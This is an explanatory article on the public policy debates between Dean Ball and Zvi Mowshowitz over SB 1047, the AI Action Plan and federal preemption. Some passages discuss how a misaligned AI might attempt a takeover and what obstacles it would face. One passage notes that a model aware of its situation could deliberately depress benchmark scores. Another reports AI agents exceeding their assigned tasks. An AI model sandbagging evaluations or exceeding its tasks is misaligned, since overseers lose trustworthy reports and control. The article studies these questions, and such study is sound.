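# The public exchanges between Dean W. Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz on AI policy

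## The two writers and the disagreement beneath their policy disputes

Dean W. Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz each write a newsletter about artificial intelligence, and since February 2024 they have argued in public over how the United States should govern it. The argument began with a California bill, SB 1047, and continued through the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the fight over state AI laws, and the June 2026 executive order on advanced models. These disputes reflect a more general disagreement about what a machine much smarter than people could do and how long a government can safely wait before it acts.

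### The writers and their newsletters

Ball has written the newsletter Hyperdimensional since early 2024, for part of that time while a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to his *Biography*, in 2025 he advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, and then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), the post announcing the move, he promised readers that nobody at the company would approve his newsletter in advance.

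Ball set out his starting point in the newsletter's first post, *Welcome to Hyperdimensional* (2024). He called himself a classical liberal and "un-apologetically pro-progress," and said government's main jobs were security, the rule of law and the protection of property. He doubted that the state could make the spread of AI "beneficial," because he doubted that anyone, including the state, knew what the word meant in this context.

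Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He began weekly posts on Covid in 2020 and later started writing weekly about AI. The core of the newsletter is a long numbered digest, which starts with what new models can do and moves on to regulation, public argument and the risk that AI kills everyone. He also publishes separate posts on individual topics. The newsletter's archive for April 2026 lists three posts on a single Anthropic model in the days before that week's digest.

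When Mowshowitz disagrees with someone at length, he quotes their post and answers it passage by passage. Ball used the same method against him in 2024. It keeps each man close to what the other wrote. But Mowshowitz's digest has room for only a few paragraphs on most items, and some of his most important disagreements with Ball appear there as brief verdicts.

### The tools they argue over

Most of the proposed laws aim at frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators need a measurable way to identify these models, and they have usually chosen the amount of computing used in training. This is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ball disliked it, and in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast on global problems, he predicted that such thresholds would "age really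 poorly." According to a summary of the conversation by the host, Rob Wiblin, Ball would rather identify companies by their research spending, because firms already track that figure for tax purposes.

A transparency requirement makes a developer publish how it tests for and reduces risks, but lets it choose the methods. It is the least demanding of the tools, and Ball already favored reporting requirements for frontier models when he was arguing against SB 1047.

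Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm, under a statute or under the common law that courts develop case by case. It applies after the harm occurs, but the prospect of a lawsuit changes what a company does beforehand. Ball values liability where it is too early to write detailed rules. He also thinks it has limits. He told 80,000 Hours that a terrorist who starts a pandemic is liable for it, but that suing a group like Al-Qaeda would do the victims little good.

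Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard or remove them without replacing them, and much of the later dispute concerns the difference. Licensing goes furthest, since a developer then needs government approval to release a model. Under de facto licensing, developers need that approval in practice although no law requires it, for instance when officials hold enough other power over a company that it can't risk provoking them.

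### Ball's case for the limits of intelligence

Much of the confusion in AI policy comes from people using the same phrase for different things. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), Ball observed that some participants expect systems that can do all human cognitive labor to arrive soon, while others think such systems are impossible. He and Mowshowitz do not disagree on this point. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains, at 80 or perhaps 90 percent within twenty years.

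In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball (2024) wrote that he and Mowshowitz "disagree profoundly" about existential risk, the danger that AI ends humanity or its control over its own future. He thought they therefore also disagreed, "quite likely, on the nature and limits of intelligence itself." He set the matter aside because he doubted that either would persuade the other.

Ball made the full case two years later in *2023*, an essay from early 2026 named for the year he formed his views. He defined intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data and conceded that machines would probably surpass people at this within a decade. But he distinguished intelligence from knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he was, Ball wrote, but would score lower on a modern physics test. Ball also argued that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would not invent all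 of modern science in a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles.

Ball next argues that even a superintelligence could not predict some processes faster than they happen. If a dry planet were about to gain rain, he thinks no computation could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes would lie in fifty years any faster than the planet itself. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. Ball expects the same problem in other complex systems, including cells, ecosystems and economies. Better models of them require experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is. That is why he has long promoted automated laboratories.

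Some knowledge is not available to read. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips. The knowledge is spread across the network of people who work there, and Taiwanese law keeps part of it secret. Ball takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Ball concludes that even a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, would fail if it tried to take over the world, even without AI-specific safeguards. The attempt would require capital, dealings with unpredictable systems, deliberately hidden knowledge, and a way past many procedures overseen by humans. Ball bases his confidence on the combination of these obstacles, and he calls the risk "highly unlikely" rather than impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, has described an AI that bootstraps its way to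 molecular nanotechnology. Ball says that if he believed an AI could do this more or less overnight, he too would support a ban on AI development.

He still expects malicious users to do serious and possibly catastrophic harm with AI, and he does not claim to know what will happen to jobs. He separates the technical problem of alignment, getting a model to adhere robustly to a set of values, from the questions of which values to choose and who chooses them. He expects people to "muddle through" the technical problem with constant small improvements, and he rejects Yudkowsky's claim that they must get it right on the first try.

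### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz discussed the essay in his digest in late March 2026. He praised it as an example of how to explain one's reasons for disagreeing, but said that Ball was wrong about intelligence and had misunderstood key parts of Yudkowsky's position. He left it to Yudkowsky to explain how.

Mowshowitz did spell out an error that he attributed to other people and expressly not to Ball. These people begin with the true statement that a superintelligent entity would have limits. They list things it could not do, things that a much smarter human could not do alone, or bottlenecks that would slow it down, and then jump to the conclusion that superintelligent AI will not differ much from today's AI. Mowshowitz was right to exempt Ball, who expects AI to match or exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies in importance. But his criticism therefore does not address Ball's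 narrower claim that the limits are enough to defeat a takeover.

Mowshowitz's reply engages more closely with Ball on alignment, though it misreads one of his analogies. Muddling through works only if there is margin for error, and Mowshowitz thinks Ball assumes such a margin because he underrates what intelligence can do. That is a fair account of how the two halves of Ball's essay depend on each other. But Mowshowitz also says that Ball sees alignment as something like an airbag in a car, when Ball uses the airbag as a contrast. An airbag is purely a safety feature, whereas Ball thinks alignment is closer to a powertrain, because nobody will hand important work to a model whose judgment they cannot trust. His optimism depends on this argument, since it gives companies a commercial reason to improve alignment, and Mowshowitz does not address it. The obvious answer is that customers pay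 for good behavior they can observe, which may not reveal what a far more capable system would do once it no longer needed their approval.

Mowshowitz made his best point in response to Ball's closing appeal to pluralism, open debate and private property. He wrote that he would agree in almost any other setting, but asked what would happen to people who kept strictly to those principles while creating a new class of minds that outcompeted them at everything. To win that contest, an AI would need to be better than humans at earning, persuading and organizing, though not able to infer relativity from a falling apple, and humans would need to keep giving it work.

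Other critics pressed harder on the same gap. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball's essay, objected that he implies an AI must be omnipotent and omniscient to wipe out humanity, then shows only that it will be neither. That is a little unfair, since Ball's list of practical obstacles does not depend on omnipotence. A commenter on Ball's essay put the objection better, arguing that predicting every river on a planet is far harder than running an economy, and that an AI able to do every economically relevant task, including building the machines that make advanced chips, would be capable enough for a takeover. The commenter granted that takeover looks unlikely if AI falls short of that, because the AI could not sustain itself afterwards.

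This makes Ball's case depend more on his TSMC example, where his position is less secure. He doubts that AI will automate the whole economy, but most of the obstacles he names are delays or human checkpoints, which need not last. He told 80,000 Hours that connecting all of the military's equipment to a common system would take fifteen or twenty years, and that some nuclear submarines will serve into the 2050s. Those are good reasons to doubt an overnight takeover, but they are little help in predicting what the situation will be in 2050.

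The most serious challenge to Ball's argument is a scenario in his own essay. He imagines a future Claude model so embedded in critical infrastructure and large organizations that Americans can hardly picture life without it, and says nobody knows how much harder it would then be to align its successor. But an AI in that position would already have the access, and much of the inside knowledge, that a would-be conqueror is supposed to lack.

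The two have also disagreed over the phrase "loss of control." Ball likes to say that humanity lost control of technology long ago, perhaps 50,000 years ago, and he compares future AIs to "the market," a force with incentives of its own that nobody directs. Mowshowitz accepted that modern life is full of systems that run without anyone in charge, but replied that people still control them in the sense that matters. For example, the asset manager BlackRock would stop buying houses if the government told it to. He also rejected the inference that losing the rest of human control would be fine because control is already incomplete, though he again said that Ball was not making this mistake.

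### When to legislate

If a dangerous AI would face many obstacles, leaving time for correction, a government can let problems take shape before it writes rules. Ball told 80,000 Hours that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive," and his main reason is that early rules are hard to undo. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to learn new skills after training. Engineers might achieve it with a very large working memory, in which case governance need not change much. Or models might rewrite their own parameters, which would pose quite different risks. Lawmakers writing rules now would have to guess which approach will succeed. Their rules might also hurt open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify, and which Ball thinks could become a check on the power of a few giant companies.

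Ball applies a higher standard to public policy than to his own bets. He may invest based on a view of the future that he holds with 60 or 70 percent confidence, but he does not think that view should bind everyone else. He makes exceptions where the threat is well defined. Quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so he thinks governments are right to adopt new encryption standards in advance, and he puts biosecurity and cyberdefense in roughly the same class. Ball also argues that choosing a model's values is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, so the state must not decide what counts as aligned.

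In the interview, Wiblin argued for moving early because rules take time to build, a government that waits for clarity may act too late, and a law passed slightly too soon at least allows for practice and revision. Ball's record gives some support to both sides. The release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 helped persuade him to support SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, so evidence can meet his threshold for action. In that case the evidence arrived before any catastrophe, and waiting works only as long as that remains true.

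Mowshowitz doubts that it will. He has long held that humanity must solve several extremely hard problems on the first try or die, and anyone who believes that cannot wait for the first disaster before legislating. Even so, as of March 2026 he opposed a pause in AI development. He wanted to lay the groundwork for one by developing the technical means to verify an international agreement, pursuing the diplomacy to reach it, and gaining enough visibility into AI development to know whether the time for a pause had come.

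Ball asked people who think this way why they would give the government more leverage, when it is itself racing to deploy AI and has shown that it will bully the companies. Mowshowitz called it a great question. He thinks the present course will probably fail, so it is worth accepting some risk that the government makes things worse. But he conceded that if officials were unreasonable or ill-intentioned enough, he would rather they stay out entirely and hope that the present course worked.

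Ball has since come to take the threat of rogue AI more seriously, but his view of the remedy has changed much less. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he did not really buy the threat of a model going rogue. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on his team's blog at OpenAI, Ball (2026) cited a recent incident at the AI company Hugging Face in which AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks. He wrote that people are right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control. He still ranked concentration of power as the largest long-run danger. For the small set of risks that need collective action, he wanted that action to be "as narrow and modest as possible."

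## California's SB 1047: what the bill said and how to read it

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on February 7, 2024. Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* the same week. He wrote that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development, requiring developers to show in advance that their models were safe, and would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models."

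Mowshowitz replied on February 14 with *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He went through the bill section by section and judged it a good-faith effort that would help on balance. But he thought it was too weak, with small fines, for example, and a "full shutdown" that covered only the copies in a developer's possession. Responding to Ball's post, he wrote that at least one of the two men was "extremely mistaken about what this bill says." Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, a week after his own first post. In May, as many other people's objections spread online, Mowshowitz collected and answered them in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. Wiener had slightly amended the bill by then.

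In the February version, a developer planning to train a covered model first had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. To do so it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one. The bill defined this as the capacity to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
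- $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could not make the determination would have to take the precautions listed in the bill. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would receive the paperwork and issue guidance, and the Attorney General could sue violators.

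### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024," or if it could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on the usual benchmarks. A second clause also covered models that fell short on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability."

Ball thought the performance test broke the promise that the bill would affect only giant companies. Open-weight models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters, so start-ups could expect to reach the covered level cheaply. Mowshowitz found the definition "clear as day." He took it to mean models as good as the current best, and he counted at most three, which were GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. None had open weights. He granted that Mistral and Meta might have to worry one day, but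 said these were not small start-ups. Ball pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released with open weights in July 2024, is a good test case for the two men's readings of the February text. Meta reported that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model on computing power alone. But Meta also reported a score of 87.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 85.1 for a version of GPT-4 and 89.1 for the newer GPT-4o. That is similar performance in any ordinary sense of the words. The model is therefore covered under both readings, since Mowshowitz's test was whether a model was as good as the state of the art. Ball had correctly predicted that open models would catch up with GPT-4, and Mowshowitz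 was right that Meta was likely to be affected.

The answer was less clear under the wording that Mowshowitz analyzed in May, which compared a model with what one trained using 10^26 operations could be expected to achieve in 2024. He put that level somewhere between GPT-4 and its successor, and was unsure whether Meta's forthcoming model would reach it.

This wording also made clear that the threshold would stay at the 2024 level while training became cheaper. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might therefore cover many more companies by 2027. He defended this by arguing that a model trained with less computing power is no less dangerous if it can do the same things. That is a sound argument for a performance test, but in making it he conceded much of Ball's forecast about who would eventually have to comply. He said a developer well behind the frontier could still get an exemption easily,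 by showing that its model was weaker than one already considered safe.

### Duties before training

Ball wrote that developers would have to satisfy the precautionary principle before training a model. Mowshowitz saw "no such rule." As he read the bill, a developer that could not show in advance that its model was safe could train it anyway and certify it afterwards. He called this an escape clause and asked whether anyone seriously objected to it.

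Ball was mostly right about the bill's text. Before training began, a developer without a positive safety determination had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow all "covered guidance" from standards bodies and industry practice, and write a detailed safety protocol with specific tests. Ball quoted the start of this list and called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong." *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, also placed the safety determinations before training.

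Ball could have pressed the point further. The last item on the list required developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Ball had quoted this in his first post but left it out of the rebuttal, and Mowshowitz omitted it from his list of the main provisions. Mowshowitz had written that nobody was saying developers couldn't train, "unless I am missing something," but this provision barred training in those cases.

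Mowshowitz was right, though, that failure to certify a model did not by itself stop a training run, and that no official had to approve the run. The bill set no waiting period, and a developer had only to send the Division a copy of its protocol, whereas Ball had imagined a process lasting months or even years. By May, Mowshowitz's own flow chart listed the protocol and the security measures among the things a developer must do "in order to train the model," although he still rejected Ball's description of them.

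Ball and Mowshowitz agreed that models are hard to assess before training. Ball observed that developers can forecast benchmark scores but not every specific ability, because new ones often emerge during training. Mowshowitz wrote that if a model is worth training, its developer probably cannot know beforehand that it will be safe. He also distrusted the shortcut that let a developer certify a model because it would score lower than a safe one, since the developer could deliberately hold the scores down, or a model that understood its situation could do so itself.

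### Open-weight models

Mowshowitz disputed the charge that SB 1047 would outlaw open models. He said the bill would ban no existing open models and exempted derivative models, meaning copies or modified versions of another model. Most open models are derivatives, because their makers start from a model such as Meta's Llama.

Ball accepted part of this. He wrote that he should have said "new open-source foundation models," the ones that developers train from scratch, and added "Mea culpa." But he maintained that the freedom to build on foundation models is worth little if nobody can lawfully release them.

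The corrected claim was still too broad, since a developer could publish the weights of any covered model that had a positive safety determination. The claim was much stronger for models with dangerous capabilities. The bill required developers to consider the capabilities that outside experts could bring out through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to prevent individuals from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause critical harm. Anyone can remove the safeguards once the weights are public, so it is hard to see how a developer that released them could have complied.

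Mowshowitz acknowledged that the bill might one day limit the capabilities of open models, at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went beyond it. He considered that a reasonable response to a real danger. In his view, people who called any safety requirement a ban on open models were admitting that open models could not be made safe. Ball thought open models improved both innovation and safety, so he saw the limit as a serious drawback.

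The exemption for derivatives also had a flaw that Mowshowitz missed in February, when he told readers that the maker of a derivative was "fine." That was true for the company doing the fine-tuning, but the original developer remained responsible, however much training someone else added. In May he gave the example of a company called Acme that starts with Meta's largest model and trains it with another 10^27 operations. Meta would have been responsible for a model that was mostly Acme's work. Mowshowitz credited several critics with noticing the problem. He proposed that Acme become responsible once its additional training exceeded 25 percent of the original computing power or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower.

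### Perjury

A developer that made a positive safety determination before training had to certify the basis for it "under penalty of perjury." Ball concluded that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, even if the developer had no part in the harm. He repeated this in the rebuttal, putting the penalty at four years in jail, and correctly complained that Mowshowitz had not mentioned perjury. But Ball also asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony," which he said perjury usually requires. He set this doubt aside because he preferred to read the bill as written.

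That doubt answered his own objection. Perjury legally requires a knowing lie, so a literal reading of a bill that uses the word has to include that requirement. A separate provision covered developers who had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks in making a determination. Their determinations did not count, and they had to meet the obligations they had avoided. That provision would make little sense if every error were already a crime.

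Mowshowitz took up the issue in May and said that only willful liars had anything to fear. He added that federal prosecutors bring 300 to 400 perjury cases a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. Prosecution was therefore unlikely, but this is the weaker part of his argument. A developer deciding whether to sign a form would want to know that an honest mistake is legal, not just that it is unlikely to be prosecuted.

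### The letter of the bill and its enforcement

Several of these disputes stemmed from a disagreement about how to read legislation. Mowshowitz accused Ball of relying on a "maximalist anti-realist reading" that assumed officials would enforce every word. He wrote that American law doesn't work that way, and that everyone would be in jail within the week if it did.

Ball replied that he knew of no other practical way to analyze a bill. He said that many laws are enforced as written, citing the difficulty of building a nuclear power plant in the United States, and that agencies often stretch their powers well beyond the text. He added that courts can narrow a bad law, but the litigation may bankrupt a young company first. If enforcement is discretionary, he asked, who would exercise that discretion, especially once AI became a partisan issue?

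In the Q&A, Mowshowitz called hostile reading an "excellent exercise" for finding loopholes and opportunities for abuse, and objected only to treating the worst case as the likely one. He also gave a good reason to leave officials some room for judgment. Companies can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, so a rule that leaves no discretion has to be much stricter to provide the same safety.

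Neither man followed his own method consistently. Ball had ignored the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence because he suspected courts would narrow it. Mowshowitz, who constantly urges people to read the bill, relied on how prosecutors usually act when he discussed perjury.

Ball's approach is better while legislators can still change the words. Mowshowitz used it himself when he proposed his fix for derivative models. He presumed that regulators and courts would avoid absurd results, but asked, "why take that chance"? Section 7 of the bill also supported Ball's caution, because it told courts to construe the bill "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Mowshowitz had passed over the closing sections as boilerplate, but that clause gives little reason to expect a narrow reading. Mowshowitz's approach is more useful for estimating a law's practical effects, and Ball had little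 evidence for his prediction that SB 1047 could end American leadership in AI.

### Liability for other people's crimes

Ball's most persistent objection was that the bill held developers responsible for what other people did with their products. In his first post, he had GPT-4 write a password-reset email for someone claiming to run the computers at a wastewater plant. A hacker could use the email to break in, and the model could not verify who was asking for it. Ball asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would use a MacBook, particularly one it had not yet built, to do substantial harm. In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published in April as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, he wrote that such a guarantee is very hard to give for any general-purpose tool.

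Mowshowitz answered that nobody was proposing a standard of "my product could never be used to do harm." The harm had to be enormous, and significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Ball's phishing email probably fails that test, since a criminal can find other help with English. But Mowshowitz saw a flaw in the test, which compared the crime with a world that had no covered models. Once such models were ordinary office tools, they might make almost any large project easier, including a criminal one. He suggested comparing each model with covered models already known to be safe.

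Mowshowitz made his more general comments on liability in response to Jeremy Howard, another critic of the bill, not Ball. He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, and that a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions was a complete defense. He added that the bill might even protect developers from ordinary lawsuits, because they could point to their compliance.

The argument continued after the amendments of August 2024, which required developers to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence cases. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball compared the bill to an imaginary law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers liable for any major harm done with a computer. The comparison is inaccurate for the amended bill. As Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*, a developer would be liable only if its model caused or materially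 enabled a catastrophe and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Victims could already sue on similar grounds under the common law.

Ball's narrower worry, that the bill would in effect impose strict liability, was more convincing. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it has been. There were no established safety standards, and a developer's safety plan was only one of several things a court could consider. The AI company Anthropic had proposed amendments that, as Ball read them, would have made the plan largely decisive. Mowshowitz conceded that judges and juries ultimately decide what "reasonable" means, but he thought the alternatives, such as a government checklist or true strict liability, were worse.

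The uncertainty was real, but most of it came from negligence law and would have remained without SB 1047. To avoid that uncertainty, Ball needed an argument against applying the common law to AI, and he later changed his mind on that subject.

### The amendments and the veto

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between March and August 2024. The amendments changed most of the clauses that Ball and Mowshowitz had argued over.

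| Disputed point | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Before training | Safety determination, or precautions and a protocol | Safety plan, cybersecurity and shutdown capability, with the specific tests due before release |
| Derivative models | Original developer responsible, whatever others add | Fine-tuner responsible above $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
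| False certification | Perjury | No criminal penalties |
| Fines on developers | Possible for any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Mowshowitz disliked the change to the first row, which Wiener made in June. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) he called it "The Big Flip" and blamed industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims." The change removed the performance test he had defended, and the new definition would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which used too little computing power. He still supported the bill. By August he was calling it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get," and he now thought its main value was that it would make companies publish their safety plans and test results.

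In a comment under his first post, Ball agreed that the bill had improved "a great deal" even before the August changes. His remaining objections were that the safety standards were unclear, the liability was unpredictable, and the Frontier Model Division would probably lack expertise and be open to political pressure. The August text abolished the Division but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Ball thought the Board was effectively the same body and that its guidance would become binding in practice. Mowshowitz stressed that nobody would have to follow the guidance. Ball was right that courts might give it weight, since the bill required developers to consider it, but the Board had much less power than the Division.

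Ball also conceded that if AI were already so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible, the amended bill would be among the lightest-touch ways to respond. He did not believe AI was that dangerous yet, and he thought public policy should "react to known facts." By this point he and Mowshowitz were arguing less about what the bill required than about whether the danger was close enough to justify it.

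The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #78* that the bill's fate would depend on Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner reported that he had concerns about which models it covered. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The performance test that Wiener removed in June would have covered some of those smaller models. Mowshowitz still called the bill a lost chance in 2026.

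## The AI Action Plan and the preemption of state laws

President Trump ordered a national AI plan in January 2025. According to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), its purpose was to sustain American "global AI dominance." The White House published the plan on July 23. Ball had been its main staff drafter. Although Mowshowitz had spent a year arguing with him over SB 1047, he titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* and closed it by thanking Ball by name.

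### The proposals and the rhetoric

Mowshowitz judged the plan by what it told federal agencies to do. He most liked the parts on dangerous capabilities. The plan called on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. It also proposed research on how models work internally and how to control them, stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and data sharing among makers of synthetic DNA so they could spot malicious customers.

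His usual complaint was that these measures were too weak. He called the biosecurity steps very helpful but nowhere near sufficient. On the model evaluations, he asked how the government would make sure it tested models before release, and what it would do if it found something. He also thought leaving out solar power and high-skilled immigration was a glaring mistake, though he didn't blame the authors, who had no power over either.

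Two provisions worried him. One limited federal contracts to developers whose language models were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias," which could have let the administration impose its own idea of neutrality. The executive order that carried this out mostly reassured him, because it applied only to government purchasing and a company could largely comply by disclosing documents such as its model's standing instructions.

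The other provision used AI funding to put pressure on states. The plan directed the White House budget office to consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding the money, and opposed funding states with burdensome AI rules. But it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." Mowshowitz asked whether "unduly restrictive" would mean any restriction at all. He would have welcomed pressure on algorithmic discrimination laws, which cover automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, but did not want it applied to New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill then awaiting the governor's signature.

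Mowshowitz expected people to call for a single federal standard, bar the states from having their own, and then leave the federal standard empty. He had reason to worry, because although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that month to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump again complained at the plan's launch about "one state holding you up."

The plan's opening pages declared that America was in a race and that winning it would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing." They did not mention that people could lose control of AI. The plan never referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Mowshowitz disliked the rhetoric but tried to ignore it wherever it did not affect the proposals. He thought the authors were preparing for AGI as best they could without being able to say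 so.

### The charge that he was too kind

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. In the comments on Mowshowitz's review, he called the plan "close to the worst piece of policy work" he had seen. He considered it a competent call to speed up a race that might kill everyone, and he did not see why competence in that cause deserved praise. He also rejected separating the plan's proposals from its rhetoric. Because the plan had no legal force and most of its proposals were vague, he argued, officials would interpret them in light of the rhetoric, dropping the parts that did not fit and adding new ones that did.

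Habryka went through the plan heading by heading and marked about half of it as bad. He especially opposed rebuilding American chip manufacturing, for which Mowshowitz had wanted a much bigger push. Habryka thought the concentration of chipmaking in very few places was the best hope for a future international agreement to slow AI down.

Mowshowitz first replied that it was hard to imagine a better plan, given who had to approve it. Habryka pointed out that Mowshowitz had called the plan good in his review without that qualification, and that the best plan this administration would ever produce could still be terrible.

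After the two talked, Mowshowitz accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he should have emphasized more how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy path. Another commenter urged him not to, because plenty of people were already attacking Trump and Mowshowitz's strength was in policy details. The following week Mowshowitz wrote that he hated the rhetoric, and that officials might take praise for the individual proposals as an endorsement of the whole approach. But he still thought the proposals were as good as anyone could reasonably have hoped for.

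Habryka's prediction about state laws held up well. By November 2025, little was left of the plan's promise to respect prudent state laws. Mowshowitz described in *AI #143* what looked like "an all-out attack by the White House" to preempt all state AI laws, with no substantive federal framework to replace them.

### Ball's draft law

Ball and two co-authors had already drafted a federal preemption bill in 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature. The bill was aimed at state laws that they considered de facto bans on open research and publishing. The newsletter From the New World announced it under the title *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

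Ball made his second attempt after leaving the government, publishing *Be It Enacted* on October 2, 2025, a few days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) explained that the law makes large AI companies publish transparency reports. Ball's proposal would have created a similar duty nationwide. Ball, who in 2024 had wanted to stop states from passing laws like SB 1047, now wanted Congress to require something close to the published safety plans that had been the mildest part of that bill.

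The accompanying draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, has two disclosure rules. The first applies to any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a safety and security framework, setting out:

- which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it tests for them
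- what precautions it takes when a model reaches a threshold
- when it would stop training or deployment

A framework must address catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control and causes more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

The second rule covers a "model specification," a document describing how a developer intends its model to behave. It would apply to makers of language models for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly American users if minors might foreseeably use their products. They would have to list the rules their models may never break, explain whose instructions take priority when users and businesses want different things, and describe their protections for minors. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both disclosure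 rules.

Ball used separate thresholds because the two documents suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to have to publish a specification but spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence would need a safety framework but not a specification, because it is spending heavily but does not plan to release anything until it has built superintelligence. Ball thought the public had an obvious interest in knowing how it was handling the risks.

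In exchange, states would have to observe a three-year learning period. During that time they could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas:

- algorithmic pricing
- algorithmic discrimination
- disclosure
- mental health

Under the draft, states could still regulate the businesses and professionals that use AI. A reader asked why Ball wanted to protect algorithmic pricing and whether states could regulate the sellers instead, which the draft would allow.

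Ball's essay described the learning period as a ban on enacting laws, but under the draft statute states may not "adopt or enforce" them. This stricter wording could have suspended SB 53's disclosure rules, depending on the meaning of "new" obligations, which the draft does not define. In another respect, the draft is narrower than the history might suggest. Its four areas do not include rules against catastrophic risk, so a state could arguably have passed SB 1047's shutdown requirement again, as long as it left out the disclosures.

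In a comment on Hyperdimensional, Ball defended displacing state disclosure rules. He said that a federal law traditionally preempts state laws on the same subject by default, and that conflicting transparency mandates would be a burden. The second point is reasonable, but the first is too strong, because many federal laws, including the minimum wage law, set a floor that states can exceed.

### His change of mind on the common law

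Ball's 2024 case against SB 1047 had rested heavily on the unpredictability of courts, but in *Be It Enacted* he relied on those same courts to deal with harms from AI. The draft statute describes the "duties of reasonable care" in the tort tradition, the common law on compensation for injuries, as better suited to a fast-moving technology than fixed regulations or licenses.

Ball called this a "change of heart" and referred readers to his earlier remarks for the explanation, though he gave some of his reasoning in the essay. A federal law, Section 230, has long protected websites from liability for what their users post. Ball thought that AI companies did not have the same protection and that the common law was already giving people redress for harm, so he considered new statutes for "accountability" unnecessary. He thought Congress might eventually have to change liability profoundly if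 it wanted a healthy AI industry, but he expected existing law to work well for at least a few years.

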